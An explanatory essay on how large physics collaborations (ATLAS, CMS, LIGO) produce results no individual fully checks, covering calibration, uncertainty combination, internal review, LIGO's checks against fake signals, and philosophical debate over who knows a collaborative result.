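# Distributed knowledge in big science: results that no single person fully understands

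## What does it mean that nobody understands the whole result?

Some instruments in physics and astronomy are too large for any one institute to build or run, so scientists and institutes form a collaboration, a formal organisation that builds and runs an experiment and publishes its results jointly. Historians call work on this scale big science. Its papers list hundreds or thousands of names. The claim that nobody on the list understands the whole result can mean several things, not all of which are true.

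ATLAS is a detector on the Large Hadron Collider, the ring near Geneva where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons. It records the tracks and energies of the particles that fly out, which physicists use to infer what briefly existed in the collision. The collaboration has over 5,500 members and 3,000 scientific authors, according to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*, and in March 2026 ATLAS (2026) listed 176 institutions in 40 countries. Building the detector took specialists in silicon sensors, superconducting magnets, muon chambers and liquid-argon calorimeters (a calorimeter absorbs a particle and measures its energy). Using it also takes programmers, statisticians and theorists.

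CMS, elsewhere on the same ring, was built by a separate collaboration with different hardware to look for many of the same things. *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) describes a silicon tracker with 66 million pixels and a calorimeter of 75,848 lead tungstate crystals, both inside a superconducting magnet six metres across. CMS has over 6,000 members in 286 institutes, according to its *Collaboration*. In October 2022, it had 2,166 physicists with doctorates, 1,228 doctoral students, 1,102 engineers and 282 technicians, and most of the rest were undergraduates (CMS, 2022). About 2,100 people sign a typical paper.

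LIGO's two detectors, at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana, use lasers to measure how much a passing gravitational wave stretches and squeezes space. In the first detection, on 14 September 2015, the effect peaked at one part in 10²¹, or four billionths of a billionth of a metre over LIGO's four-kilometre arms (Abbott and colleagues, 2016, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*). LIGO's *Our Collaborations* mentions skills in lasers, optics, materials science and engineering, and the work also requires relativity and data analysis. LIGO's *GWTC-5.0* (2026) puts its membership at more than 1,600 scientists. They work with about 1,000 people in Virgo, the Italian-based counterpart, and over 400 in Japan's KAGRA. Together they have confirmed 390 events.

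### How physicists state a measurement

A detector produces electrical signals. To convert these signals into energies, physicists calibrate the instrument by adjusting its readings until they give the right answer for something already known. The Z boson works well for this because earlier experiments measured its mass very precisely and because it sometimes decays into an electron and its antiparticle, which the detector records easily. In *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2012) used Z decays to correct its photon energies by about one per cent.

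Some simulation programs generate artificial collisions according to theory, and others trace each resulting particle through a computer model of the detector. Physicists use them to predict what the detector should record in two cases, one where a new particle exists and one where only familiar processes occur. They call events from the new particle the signal and events from familiar processes the background.

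ATLAS measured the mass of its new particle as 126.0 ± 0.4 (stat) ± 0.4 (sys) GeV. A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV. The statistical uncertainty ("stat") is the scatter that comes from having a limited number of events, and four times as much data would halve it. The systematic uncertainty ("sys") comes from imperfect knowledge of the instrument, the simulation or the theory. For example, photons lose energy in the material in front of the calorimeter, and ATLAS's physicists did not know exactly how much material was there. More collisions don't always reduce the systematic uncertainty, but they can, because they also produce more Z bosons to calibrate with.

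By custom, particle physicists claim a discovery only at "five sigma" or above. Sigma is the standard deviation, the usual measure of random scatter. Physicists compute the p-value, the probability that background alone would produce an excess at least as large as the one detected if there were no new particle. They then convert it into a number of sigmas on a bell curve. Five sigma corresponds to about one chance in 3.5 million. ATLAS reported 5.9 sigma, or 1.7 chances in a billion, and CMS reported 5.0.

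Those figures are for an excess at one particular mass. A fluke somewhere in the whole range searched is more likely, because there are more places for one to appear. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. The p-value is also not the probability that the discovery is wrong, because the calculation includes only the systematic uncertainties that somebody thought to list and leaves out any mistake that nobody suspected.

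### Three claims about the Higgs boson

To say that nobody understands the whole result can mean that nobody did all the work, that nobody could check all of it, or that nobody can follow, even in outline, how the evidence supports the conclusion. The last would be by far the most alarming. The Higgs boson is a good example for comparing these meanings. Theorists proposed it as part of an explanation of how elementary particles get their mass, and nearly fifty years later, in July 2012, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations both reported a particle that fitted the proposal.

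Nobody did all the work, and the ATLAS Collaboration dedicated its paper to colleagues who had died before they could see what their contributions led to. But this doesn't mean that nobody can know the result. In *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, Uygun Tunç (2023) distinguishes producing knowledge from possessing it, and argues that individuals can know what only a group could have produced.

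Probably nobody could check all the work either, though this is an inference from what the work involved and has not been tested. To check just the part of the ATLAS search that used pairs of photons, a person would have to judge the criteria by which software tells a photon from a spray of other particles, and the theorists' calculation of how often collisions should make a Higgs boson. ATLAS used ten programs to generate simulated collisions across the search, and the checker would need to know the weaknesses of the relevant ones. The checker would also have to judge the choice of curve to describe the background, which the analysts made separately for each category of event after testing the candidates for bias. People spend careers on single items in that list. A patient person could learn one, perhaps several, but hardly all of them and the rest of the experiment too.

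That nobody can follow the argument in outline is false, and the easiest way to show it is to give the outline. A Higgs boson decays almost at once, now and then into two photons. From the photons' energies E₁ and E₂ and the angle θ between them, a physicist can work out the mass m of whatever produced them (in units where the speed of light is 1):

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

Photon pairs from unrelated processes have a wide range of masses, which form a smooth curve on a graph. Pairs from a Higgs boson all have nearly the same mass, so they form a bump on that curve. ATLAS had 59,039 candidate pairs between 100 and 160 GeV and expected about 190 of them to come from a Higgs boson.

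A rough calculation shows how hard that bump is to see. If the candidates were spread evenly, there would be about 1,000 per GeV, so a window four GeV wide would hold some 3,900, with a random scatter of about 60 (the square root). The window should also catch about 140 Higgs events, an excess of a little over two sigma, which is too weak to be convincing. So ATLAS sorted the pairs into ten categories, some with a sharper bump or less background than others, and searched for other decays too. Higgs decays to four electrons or muons have very little background. ATLAS expected about 5 background events near 125 GeV and found 13, which chance alone would produce about once in 640 tries. Combining these channels with another involving W bosons, and with earlier searches, reduced the probability of chance alone producing such an excess to 1.7 in a billion. The CMS Collaboration, with its own detector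 and analysts, put the mass at 125.3 GeV, which differs from ATLAS's value by less than the two experiments' combined uncertainty.

Many physicists can give that explanation, including plenty who never worked on either experiment. The same goes for LIGO. The LIGO Scientific and Virgo Collaborations (2016), in *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914*, worked through the first detection with arithmetic that a reader can verify with pencil and paper. They read off the frequency f of the wave and the rate ḟ at which it rose. A formula that combines Newton's laws with Einstein's expression for the energy in gravitational waves turns these into the "chirp mass", a particular combination of the masses of two orbiting bodies:

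chirp mass = (c³/G) × [(5/96)³ π⁻⁸ f⁻¹¹ ḟ³]^(1/5)

The answer is about 30 times the mass of the Sun, or about 35 each if the two bodies have equal mass. At its strongest, the wave had a frequency of about 150 cycles a second. Such a wave oscillates twice per orbit, so the bodies were circling each other 75 times a second and, by Kepler's law, were only 350 km apart. Ordinary stars would have collided long before they got so close. Neutron stars are small enough but collapse above about three solar masses, which leaves only black holes.

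However, the LIGO exercise begins with data from which filters have already removed known instrumental noise, and the Higgs argument assumes that the photon energies are right. A reader who follows either outline can see why sound data would support the conclusion, but has to trust someone else's word that the data are sound.

### Depending on work one cannot judge

Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when someone relies on another person's work for a belief they have not checked, and often could not check. John Hardwig brought it to their attention in 1985. Susann Wagenknecht later observed scientists at work in a molecular biology laboratory and a planetary science group, and concluded that the term covers two different situations. *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* (Jebeile, 2018) quotes her definition, in which a scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque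 if the scientist lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work herself and to assess it in depth. It is translucent if she has that expertise but relies on the colleague anyway, usually for lack of time. Many real cases fall between the two. Even translucent dependence requires some trust, because a scientist who can judge her colleague's data and reasoning still has to assume that he took the measurements properly.

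A person may be unable to check the whole of a result because they lack either the time or the skill. A photon specialist in ATLAS could redo another photon specialist's work, given a free year, but could not redo the theorist's calculation of the production rate without first training as a theorist.

Jebeile studies Herschel, a space telescope that observed some of the coldest and most distant objects in the universe from 2009 to 2013. Its readings went to an operations centre in Darmstadt, then to a science centre in Madrid and to three instrument teams, who converted them into physical units and then into usable images, with each step using the output of the one before. In practice, Jebeile writes, no one could have had the expertise to redo every step. Anyone working on a later step who cannot judge the earlier ones will build on their errors. At the end of the Herschel mission, scientists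 found faults in their maps that came from the processing, so they revised the software and redid the calculations. An astrophysicist who worked on the data products estimated that they took two to four years to stabilise.

The scientists faced other obstacles besides missing expertise. Teams had exclusive access to their data for ten to twenty months. The maker of the star tracker, which works out where the telescope is pointing, withheld its specifications as industrial property, so the scientists had to monitor and improve the pointing accuracy themselves. The software also ran more steps than anyone could follow. Jebeile counts all three as sources of opacity. No amount of training would have removed them, unlike the opacity Wagenknecht described.

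### Knowing, checking and understanding

Someone who reads about the Higgs boson in a reliable newspaper knows that it exists. A programmer might check that the analysis code returns the published number without knowing why the number matters. A lecturer who explains the bump in the data to students understands why the evidence supports the result, but may be unable to check one crystal of the CMS calorimeter.

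Knowledge passes easily from one person to another. Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, imagines a theatregoer stuck behind a pillar, whose neighbour whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona. The theatregoer now knows this because the neighbour saw it. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can pass in the same way. Malfatti reads Linda Zagzebski, Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills as holding that it cannot. On their view, a teacher can arrange the conditions for understanding, but the student has to do the understanding and deserves all the credit for it. Malfatti argues that understanding can rest on other people's epistemic work just as knowledge can, although she is not sure that the two positions strictly contradict each other.

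The lecturer's case suggests that they need not. She has to grasp for herself why a bump on a smooth curve points to a particle, but she relies on others for the facts that go into the explanation. If the calorimeter experts had botched the calibration, she would have a clear explanation of something that never happened. So a person can take the parts of an explanation from others but has to see unaided how the parts fit together. In a large collaboration, many people see this in outline, and perhaps no one sees it in full detail.

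### The rule

It may not matter that nobody understands the whole result, as long as trustworthy people handle the details. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), Koskinen reports that philosophers who study science as a social activity largely agree on what scientists need in order to depend on work they cannot judge. A scientist can simply rely on a thermometer, but has to trust a colleague whose work she cannot judge. On this view, trust makes sense only towards agents whom others can hold to account.

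Big science might operate by the rule that every part of a result has a named human who understands it well enough to defend it and who answers for it if it is wrong, even if nobody understands the whole. This is a claim about how collaborations actually work, so it could be false. Herschel's star tracker is a difficult case for the rule, because the people who understood the device would not explain it to the scientists who depended on it. The rule would fail if some part had no one left who understood it. Even if the rule held, the result could still be wrong if the mistake lay between two parts and each person responsible assumed the other was handling it.

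## How do thousands of people produce one measurement?

A measurement in particle physics passes through many groups before publication, and most of them never see the others' work in detail. *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes nearly the whole process for one result. The collaboration looked for Higgs bosons decaying to two photons in collisions from 2016 to 2018 and measured a mass of 125.13 ± 0.15 GeV.

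### From collisions to photons

CERN's staff run the collider, and the collaborations run the detectors. Merz and Sorgner (2022) interviewed 30 members of ATLAS for *Organizational complexity in big science* and argue that this division helps members by letting them concentrate on their detector without also mastering the accelerator. The technical coordinator of ATLAS is responsible for dealings with the accelerator's staff, and everyone else can more or less take the beam as given.

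The collider produces about 600 million collisions a second, according to Raynaud's *Collaborative Networks in Particle Physics*. That is too many to store, so the trigger, a system of electronics and software, selects which events to keep. In CMS, the first stage processes each event within about four microseconds and keeps around 100,000 events a second. A computer farm then cuts these to a few thousand. For the Higgs measurement, the trigger kept events with two photons whose momentum perpendicular to the beam exceeded 30 and 18 GeV. In 2017, when the collisions became more intense, CMS raised the lower threshold to 22 GeV.

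The trigger specialists give analysts the surviving events and the trigger's efficiency, which is the fraction of suitable events it kept. Analysts can test the efficiency on familiar particles, but they can't recover an event the trigger threw away.

In the next step, reconstruction, software turns electrical signals into a list of particles. To find a photon, the program locates a calorimeter crystal with more energy than its neighbours, adds adjoining crystals, and merges nearby clusters in case the photon split into an electron and its antiparticle on the way. A machine-learning program trained on simulated photons then corrects for energy that escaped. The software must also find where the photons started, because the mass formula needs the angle between the two photons. Photons leave no track, and one event contains many collisions, so another program selects the most likely starting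 point from the tracks of other particles. In simulated Higgs decays, the selected point is within a centimetre of the true one 79% of the time.

Reconstruction experts deliver their work as a software release, a numbered version of the programs that the whole collaboration uses. CERN's computing centre sends the data to eleven large centres for processing, and they pass it to smaller centres where physicists do their analyses. A physicist at one of these can use the release to identify photons and estimate their energies, and will probably never read most of the code.

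The analysts also need simulated collisions, for which they depend on people outside the collaboration. Theorists wrote the programs that CMS used to generate Higgs bosons and the particles around them, and a separate group of developers maintains GEANT4, which simulates the detector. The expected rate of Higgs production came from the LHC Higgs Working Group, which compiles such calculations for all the experiments. CMS's physicists can correct the simulation where it disagrees with real Z bosons, but they can't check it against a known Higgs boson mass, since that is what they are trying to measure.

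### Setting the energy scale

If every photon energy were 0.1% too high, the mass would also be 0.1% too high, or about 0.125 GeV. That is nearly as large as CMS's entire uncertainty, so much of the work goes into calibration, which CMS did in three stages.

The calibrators began with Z decays to an electron and its antiparticle, and made separate corrections for different parts of the detector, energies and periods. The Z mass they used came from four experiments at LEP, the collider that occupied the same tunnel until 2000. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (2026) gives it as 91.1876 ± 0.0021 GeV and attributes most of the uncertainty to the calibration of LEP's beam energy. So anyone who uses a photon energy from CMS also relies on the people who measured LEP's beam. This reliance adds little uncertainty here, because an error of 0.0021 GeV in the Z mass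 would move the Higgs mass by only about 0.003 GeV.

However, a photon's shower of particles develops about 7 mm deeper in the crystal than an electron's, and radiation does most of its damage at the crystal's front. CMS's lasers track the average damage, but not how differently it affects photons and electrons. The calibrators therefore calculated this difference, using separate programs to simulate the showers, the damage, and the path of light through the crystal. In an earlier measurement, they had relied on simulation for the whole step from electrons to photons, which was the largest source of systematic uncertainty.

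This time they added a direct check. A Z boson sometimes decays into two muons and a photon, and if the muons' momenta are right, the photon's energy can be calculated from the Z mass. The resulting corrections were as large as 1% in some parts of the detector. But this method makes the photon energies depend on the muon specialists' calibration. The photon calibrators therefore repeated their calculation with each of the muon specialists' uncertainties in turn and noted how much the result changed. The photon energies changed by between 0.02% and 0.05%, which led to an uncertainty of 0.055 GeV in the Higgs mass. The photon calibrators could use the muon group's numbers without knowing how the group had arrived at them.

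The largest systematic uncertainty, 0.074 GeV, came from having too few of those muon-and-photon events in both the data and the simulation. More collisions should reduce it.

The analysts who wrote the paper began looking for Higgs bosons only at this stage. About one Higgs boson in 430 decays to two photons. The analysts trained a classifier to score each photon pair by how much it resembled such a decay, choosing inputs so that selecting high scores would not distort the smooth background. They sorted the pairs into 20 categories by score, part of the detector and data-taking period. In each category they fitted a bump, whose shape came from simulation, on top of a smooth curve. Theory does not specify that curve exactly, so the fit could use any of several families of functions, and the analysts included that choice in the uncertainty. They estimated that the data contained about 4,320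 Higgs bosons.

### A calibration as one adjustable parameter

By the time of the fit, the calibrators' work has been reduced to a few numbers. *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2015) shows how this works. It combines four measurements from 2011 and 2012 data, because each experiment measured the mass using decays to two photons and decays to four leptons (here, electrons or muons).

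| Measurement | Statistical (GeV) | Systematic (GeV) | Total (GeV) | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, two photons | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 19% |
| ATLAS, four leptons | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 18% |
| CMS, two photons | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 40% |
| CMS, four leptons | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 23% |

The weights are proportional to one over the square of the total uncertainty, so the most precise measurement counts for most.

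Take the uncertain amount of material in front of ATLAS's calorimeter. The calibration experts studied the problem at length, and for the two-photon measurement the outcome was that a mistake of one standard deviation would move the mass by 0.15 GeV. Suppose that this were the only systematic uncertainty. Let k be the size of the mistake in standard deviations, so that k = 0 means the calibration was exactly right. If the true mass is m, the bump should appear at m + 0.15k. The fit then looks for the values of m and k that make this quantity smallest:

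Q = (observed peak − m − 0.15k)² / 0.43² + k²

The first term grows when the prediction misses the data, and the second grows when the fit departs from what the calibration experts delivered. For each possible m, the computer finds the best k, a step that physicists call profiling. The algebra then gives

Q = (observed peak − m)² / (0.43² + 0.15²)

This is what the analysts would have had without k, except that the uncertainty has grown from 0.43 to about 0.46 GeV. Physicists call k a nuisance parameter because they have to allow for it but aren't trying to measure it. The real fit had about 300 nuisance parameters. Roughly 100 described the background curves, and most of the others stood for systematic uncertainties, as k does. The material in front of ATLAS's calorimeter contributed only 0.03 GeV to the uncertainty of the combined result, because the measurement it affects had 19% of the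 weight.

Whoever runs the fit has to know both the size of the calibration uncertainty and what it represents, because that determines which measurements share it. The ATLAS and CMS Collaborations used separate parameters for their energy calibrations, since their detectors and procedures had almost nothing in common except the Z mass. They used the same parameters in both experiments for uncertainties in the theory. If they had treated a shared error as two independent ones, the average would have looked more precise than it was.

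A fit sometimes reveals a bad calibration. If several measurements share a parameter and the data move it far from zero, the analysts will ask the calibration group what happened. But the analysts trust the experts on the size of the uncertainty. If the experts had written 0.15 instead of 0.30, the fit would probably have run normally and produced an uncertainty that was too small.

The combined mass was 125.09 GeV. To separate statistical from systematic uncertainty, the physicists fixed the systematic parameters at their best-fit values and ran the fit again, which left 0.21 GeV of statistical uncertainty. The systematic uncertainty was 0.11 GeV, nearly all of it from the energy and momentum calibrations. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so the total is √(0.21² + 0.11²), or 0.24 GeV.

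The four measurements did not agree especially well. ATLAS's two-photon mass was higher than CMS's by 1.3 ± 0.6 GeV, and its four-lepton mass was lower by 0.9 ± 0.7 GeV. Chance alone would produce a spread this large about one time in ten, so combining them was reasonable, though a calibration error in one of the photon measurements could have produced the same pattern. Later data make such an error less likely. Using collisions from 2015 to 2018, ATLAS measured 125.17 GeV from two photons and CMS measured 125.13 GeV.

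ATLAS and CMS have not replaced their joint value for the Higgs boson mass, 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV. In August 2026, *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* (2026) still used it in an ATLAS study of how Higgs bosons form and decay, so the result of one long chain of work is now an input to another. Each collaboration has since measured the mass more precisely on its own. The most precise value that CMS cites is ATLAS's 125.11 ± 0.11 GeV. CMS has 125.06 ± 0.14 GeV from all its two-photon data and 125.04 ± 0.12 GeV from its more recent four-lepton data. Averaging these three with the usual weights gives roughly 125.07 ± 0.07 GeV, but that uncertainty is too small because both CMS results depend on the same kind of muon calibration, and a proper combination needs someone who knows which uncertainties overlap.

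As the statistical uncertainty falls, effects that were once negligible begin to matter. Photon pairs from Higgs bosons and from ordinary processes interfere, as waves do, which shifts the bump slightly. In 2015 the two collaborations expected a shift of a few hundredths of a GeV and left it out. In 2026 CMS estimated the shift at 0.027 GeV and counted all of it as uncertainty.

### Internal review

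Before a collaboration submits a paper to a journal, it checks the analysis in an internal review. ATLAS and CMS follow similar steps, with somewhat different names and procedures. The analysts first write an analysis note, an internal document that is usually much longer than the paper and covers the selection, corrections, uncertainties and cross-checks. Readers of the note can find a missing uncertainty or a choice that the analysts never justified, but they can't find a bug in the code if the note describes what the code was supposed to do.

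The analysts then answer questions, often for months, from a small committee of collaboration members who did not work on the analysis. CMS calls it an analysis review committee and ATLAS an editorial board. Its members can ask for new tests, and experienced ones recognise mistakes they have seen before. But they seldom redo the calibrations or the reconstruction, which other specialists have reviewed separately. An error in one of these can affect many analyses without any committee noticing, even if each does its job properly.

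In a blind analysis, the analysts fix their method while the result is hidden, and reviewers decide when the method is ready for the result to be revealed, or "unblinded". Analysts can hide part of the data from themselves even when everyone roughly knows the answer. CMS, for example, chose its candidate background curves using photon pairs with masses outside the range 115 to 135 GeV. Requiring approval before unblinding helps prevent people from adjusting the method until they like the answer. It does not protect against a wrong energy scale, which would produce the same error in the mass with or without blinding.

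Finally, the draft goes to every member of the collaboration for comment. This is the only stage when almost all the relevant expertise is available at once, so a muon specialist may notice that the analysts have misread a muon uncertainty. But most of these readers see only the paper and perhaps the note, and with thousands of them, each can easily assume that someone else has checked the difficult part.

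ATLAS physicists interviewed by Merz and Sorgner said that more committees and coordinators oversee publications now than in earlier experiments. They tended to find the many approval steps cumbersome but also valued them. One former doctoral student credited the "structure and bureaucracy that keeps everything in place". We can't tell from these opinions how many errors the committees catch.

### Checking LIGO's first detection

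The signal that reached LIGO's detectors on 14 September 2015, now called GW150914, looked almost too good to be real. Evans recalls in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain* that many, if not all, of the scientists who knew about it assumed it was fake. They had good reason, because LIGO's staff sometimes push on the detector's mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave, and in a "blind injection" they don't tell their colleagues. In 2010 the collaboration spent six months on a strong signal and concluded that it was a gravitational wave, then learned just before submitting the paper that it was fake. *Certainty is a contact sport* quotes Nicola Twilley's account of the 2010 episode in *The New Yorker*.

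This time nobody had made an official injection. The formal observing run had not yet started, and the injection software was still under development. Nobody had yet worked out what push on Livingston's mirrors would produce a given signal.

The instrument teams then checked whether an ordinary disturbance could have caused the signal. According to LIGO (2024), LIGO makes more than 200,000 auxiliary measurements of its detectors and their surroundings, and its staff had made loud noises, shaken the ground and applied magnetic fields to learn how strongly each affects the data. LIGO used these results in its October 2015 instrument report to calculate how large a disturbance would have been needed to produce the signal (LIGO, 2015). A magnetic disturbance would have changed the magnetometer reading by 16,000 counts, and a vibration would have registered 30 to 50 times above the noise in the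 vibration sensors, but the sensors showed neither.

The data analysts had to estimate how often noise alone would produce a matching signal in both detectors. They needed 16 days of data with both running properly, which took from 12 September to 20 October to collect because the detectors often dropped out. Using one search program, they found that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 200,000 years, a significance of more than 5.1 sigma. Another program gave 6.6 sigma, and a third, which looks for bursts of any shape, gave about 4.4 to 4.6.

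A Detection Committee of 15 people from LIGO and Virgo reviewed all of this. *Report of the Detection Committee* (Whitcomb, 2016), dated 18 January 2016, gives a unanimous yes to the main question. It also acknowledges that some reviews of the search software finished late, some without full agreement from the search groups, and that the committee could not evaluate them independently. The committee relied instead on several separate searches having found the same event. Where their statistics disagreed, it recommended using the more cautious figures in the paper.

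Agreement between searches is good evidence against a bug in any one program but no evidence against a fault in the data they all share, so the claim depended heavily on the instrument teams. The committee also asked for a wait of two to four days before the vote on the paper, so that members could read a new draft that included material still under review. The paper came out on 11 February 2016.

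### Could insiders have planted the signal?

These checks might not have exposed a colleague who knew about them and planted the signal. LIGO therefore investigated whether someone could have done this by replacing the stored data, altering the control software or attaching a device to the electronics.

Replacing the data was harder than it first looked, because the observatories quickly copied their data to other sites and the control system recorded the signal at more than 30 points between the light sensors and the mirrors, with different filters in between. A forger would have had to reproduce every version. Evans used the recordings from the light sensors to calculate what 30 later recordings should contain, and the actual recordings matched. When he did the same for a signal deliberately injected partway along the chain, the mismatch was obvious.

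Tampering through software was harder to rule out. LIGO's computer staff compared the programs at both observatories with archived versions and read the most critical code line by line. They could not exclude a separate program that had run once and erased itself, because they had not been keeping the necessary logs. By a second detection, on 26 December, they were keeping those logs and the machines had restarted, which made a hidden program less likely.

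According to *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection* (Evans, 2015), the easiest way to fake the signal was to hide something like an iPod in the electronics that push on the mirrors. The investigators had found that the monitors on that equipment were not sensitive enough to register a fake signal of the right size. Inspectors photographed the electronics on 22 September at Livingston and 29 September at Hanford, and nothing was plugged into the front, but a culprit could have put the device inside the box. The culprit would have needed to compute a convincing waveform, adjust it for the electronics at each site, time it to the millisecond, spend hours alone with the equipment in both Louisiana and Washington state, and later go back to remove the device. "I don't know anyone who could do it all," Evans wrote.

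He concluded that the fraud would have required several insiders. Whitcomb described a group of experts with very different skills, but neither said how many people it would have taken. According to Twilley's article, LIGO's leaders identified four people who might have known enough to fake the signal, and questioned all of them. That is hard to reconcile with Evans's remark, unless the leaders were asking who understood the system well enough and Evans was asking who could also have done it unnoticed at both sites.

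The division of expertise gave LIGO some protection against fraud, because it left hardly anyone with enough knowledge to forge the data, just as it left hardly anyone able to check the whole experiment. It didn't protect against honest mistakes, which people can make without understanding the whole system. The committee still couldn't exclude the self-erasing program on technical evidence alone, and it called the idea implausible partly because it would take "a nefarious conspiracy among highly trusted colleagues". The 390 events that LIGO and its partners have now confirmed are better evidence that black holes merge, because conspirators would have had to keep faking them for years.

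## Who knows the result: each member, the collaboration or nobody?

LIGO's Detection Committee unanimously endorsed the first detection, although its members had to take some of the software reviews on trust. Philosophers usually say that a person knows a claim if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reasons for believing it. The committee members believed that two black holes had merged, and they were almost certainly right. It is less clear that their reasons were good enough, because other people held much of the evidence. Some philosophers conclude that only the collaboration can know such a result, and at least one argues that we can describe how the result came about without mentioning a knower.

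### Ninety-nine authors

In 1983, physicists working at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center published a measurement of how often a beam of photons produces charmed particles, short-lived particles that contain a charm quark. The paper had 99 authors. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, reports what one of them, William Bugg, told him about the work. It took about 50 person-years to build the equipment and improve the accelerator, and perhaps another 50 to collect the data. Five regional groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events, 47 of which had charm. One group spent 60 person-years on a third of the data.

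Hardwig concluded that many who sign such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. A few people who had not masterminded the experiment wrote the draft, and the others met to argue over it. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Even a genius who lived long enough to do everything alone would not have solved the problem, because Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

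Hardwig then reduced this kind of research to five people:

- A knows m.
- B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

In the search for the Higgs boson, A might be a simulation expert who knows that simulated photons behave like real ones (m), and B might know that ordinary processes produce a smooth curve (n). C, a calibrator, can infer from m that the measured energies are right (o). D sees a bump in the data and infers that there is a new particle (p), and E reads about it.

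Hardwig thought it very unattractive to say that nobody in this chain knows p, because most of science would then not be knowledge. The two remaining options are that D and E know p "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim, or that only the community of all five knows it. Philosophers call this choice Hardwig's dilemma. Under the second option, D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suggested that this option might be easier to accept, since it preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence.

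An obvious reply is that the word of a competent physicist is itself evidence for E. Hardwig answered that E's reasons only show that D knows what he is talking about. He argued that the case for p is no stronger once E has heard of it, and that if another expert had evidence against p, E's trust in D would add nothing to D's side. This is debatable, because a physicist's report makes p more probable for someone who hasn't seen the data, and in ordinary usage that makes it evidence. But Hardwig anticipated the objection and pointed out that E's reasons would still depend on D's. In a further paper in 1991, according to Uygun Tunç, he analysed trust in another person's word as trust in that person's competence and moral character.

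### Pooling what the members know

Logicians have a precise way to describe what a group knows between them. They begin with a set of possibilities, each a way that things might be. A person knows a claim if it is true in every possibility that she cannot rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if it is true in every possibility that no member can rule out. If Rᵢ(w) is the set of possibilities that member i cannot rule out when the actual situation is w, then

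group G has distributed knowledge of q at w ⇔ q is true at every possibility in ⋂ Rᵢ(w)

where ⋂ means the overlap of the members' sets.

The philosopher Alexander Bird invented an example that shows how this works. A physicist establishes p, and a mathematician proves that p implies q. They don't talk to each other. There are four possibilities:

| Possibility | Can the physicist rule it out? | Can the mathematician rule it out? |
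|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | No | No |
| p true, q false | No | Yes |
| p false, q true | Yes | No |
| p false, q false | Yes | No |

The physicist does not know q, because as far as she knows, p could be true and q false. The mathematician does not know q either, because as far as he knows, both could be false. But q is true in the only possibility consistent with what both of them know, so the pair have distributed knowledge of q.

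Distributed knowledge of q is much weaker than knowing q. If the physicist lives in Lima and the mathematician in Oslo, and neither has heard of the other, they still have distributed knowledge of q, but nobody will publish q or use it. The logic also treats everyone as a perfect reasoner. Someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic counts as knowing every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved. By this standard, ATLAS's members may have had distributed knowledge of a new particle as soon as they had recorded enough collisions and understood their detector, even though somebody still had to run the fit to find it.

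The logic of distributed knowledge also treats whatever a member knows as true by definition, so pooling what members know can never lead to a false conclusion. In a laboratory, though, colleagues sometimes pass on mistakes. If a calibrator is confident but wrong, combining her work with everyone else's will give a wrong mass.

Bird's example goes a step beyond pooling. In the version Kallestrup gives in *Who Knows?*, a physicist confirms an interpretation of string theory, and a mathematician proves that parallel universes exist if that interpretation is correct. Both send their results to an assistant, who completes a draft written in advance and publishes it. Kallestrup argues that the team now knows that parallel universes exist, even though neither researcher has heard the other's result and the assistant can't follow the physics or the mathematics.

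But the assistant can presumably read the title of the paper. If people can know things vicariously, as in Hardwig's first option, the assistant may well know that parallel universes exist, much as a newspaper reader knows about the Higgs boson. So the example should only persuade someone who has already rejected that option. Uygun Tunç objects instead that nothing in the story would change if one or both researchers had died before publication, and she finds it hard to see what makes them a group. Kallestrup would probably point to their joint plan, because he requires a group to have assigned roles, common aims and shared intentions, which the inhabitants of Edinburgh, for example, don't have. But if both researchers had died, they would no longer have any intentions, and the paper would still be published.

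In the Higgs case, individual physicists believed the result. Whoever ran the final fit saw the answer, and the draft went to the whole collaboration, so we can identify people who believed in the new particle without supposing that the group has a mind of its own. We still have to explain how any of them could be justified enough to know that it existed.

### The experiment as the knower

One approach begins with distributed cognition, the view that a system of people and instruments can carry out a cognitive task. Karin Knorr Cetina, a sociologist who observed particle physics experiments at CERN, took this view further in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), where she treats the experiment itself, including its machines, as the knower. Her best argument is that no individual or small group could produce such results, and that physicists acknowledge this by listing everyone as an author. Members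 of the experiment constantly exchange what they have learned, both in meetings and in informal gatherings afterwards. In a passage that Uygun Tunç quotes, Knorr Cetina writes that "No individual knows it all", but that the experiment produces knowledge through this conversation with itself. She even attributes "a sort of consciousness" to the experiment.

Uygun Tunç objects that Knorr Cetina doesn't supply the argument needed to get from the fact that the members can't produce the result without each other to the conclusion that the collaboration itself knows it. An orchestra can play a symphony that no violinist could play alone, but we don't infer from this that the orchestra itself hears the symphony.

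The philosopher Ronald Giere agreed that a whole system produces the result, but he saw no need to say that the system knows it. He had observed work at a cyclotron, a kind of particle accelerator, at Indiana University. He thought it was a mistake to ask who was gathering the data, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and people were gathering it together. He recommended writing "This experiment has shown that" without naming a knower. This approach is attractive because it lets us describe how everyone's work led to the result without supposing that a laboratory has beliefs.

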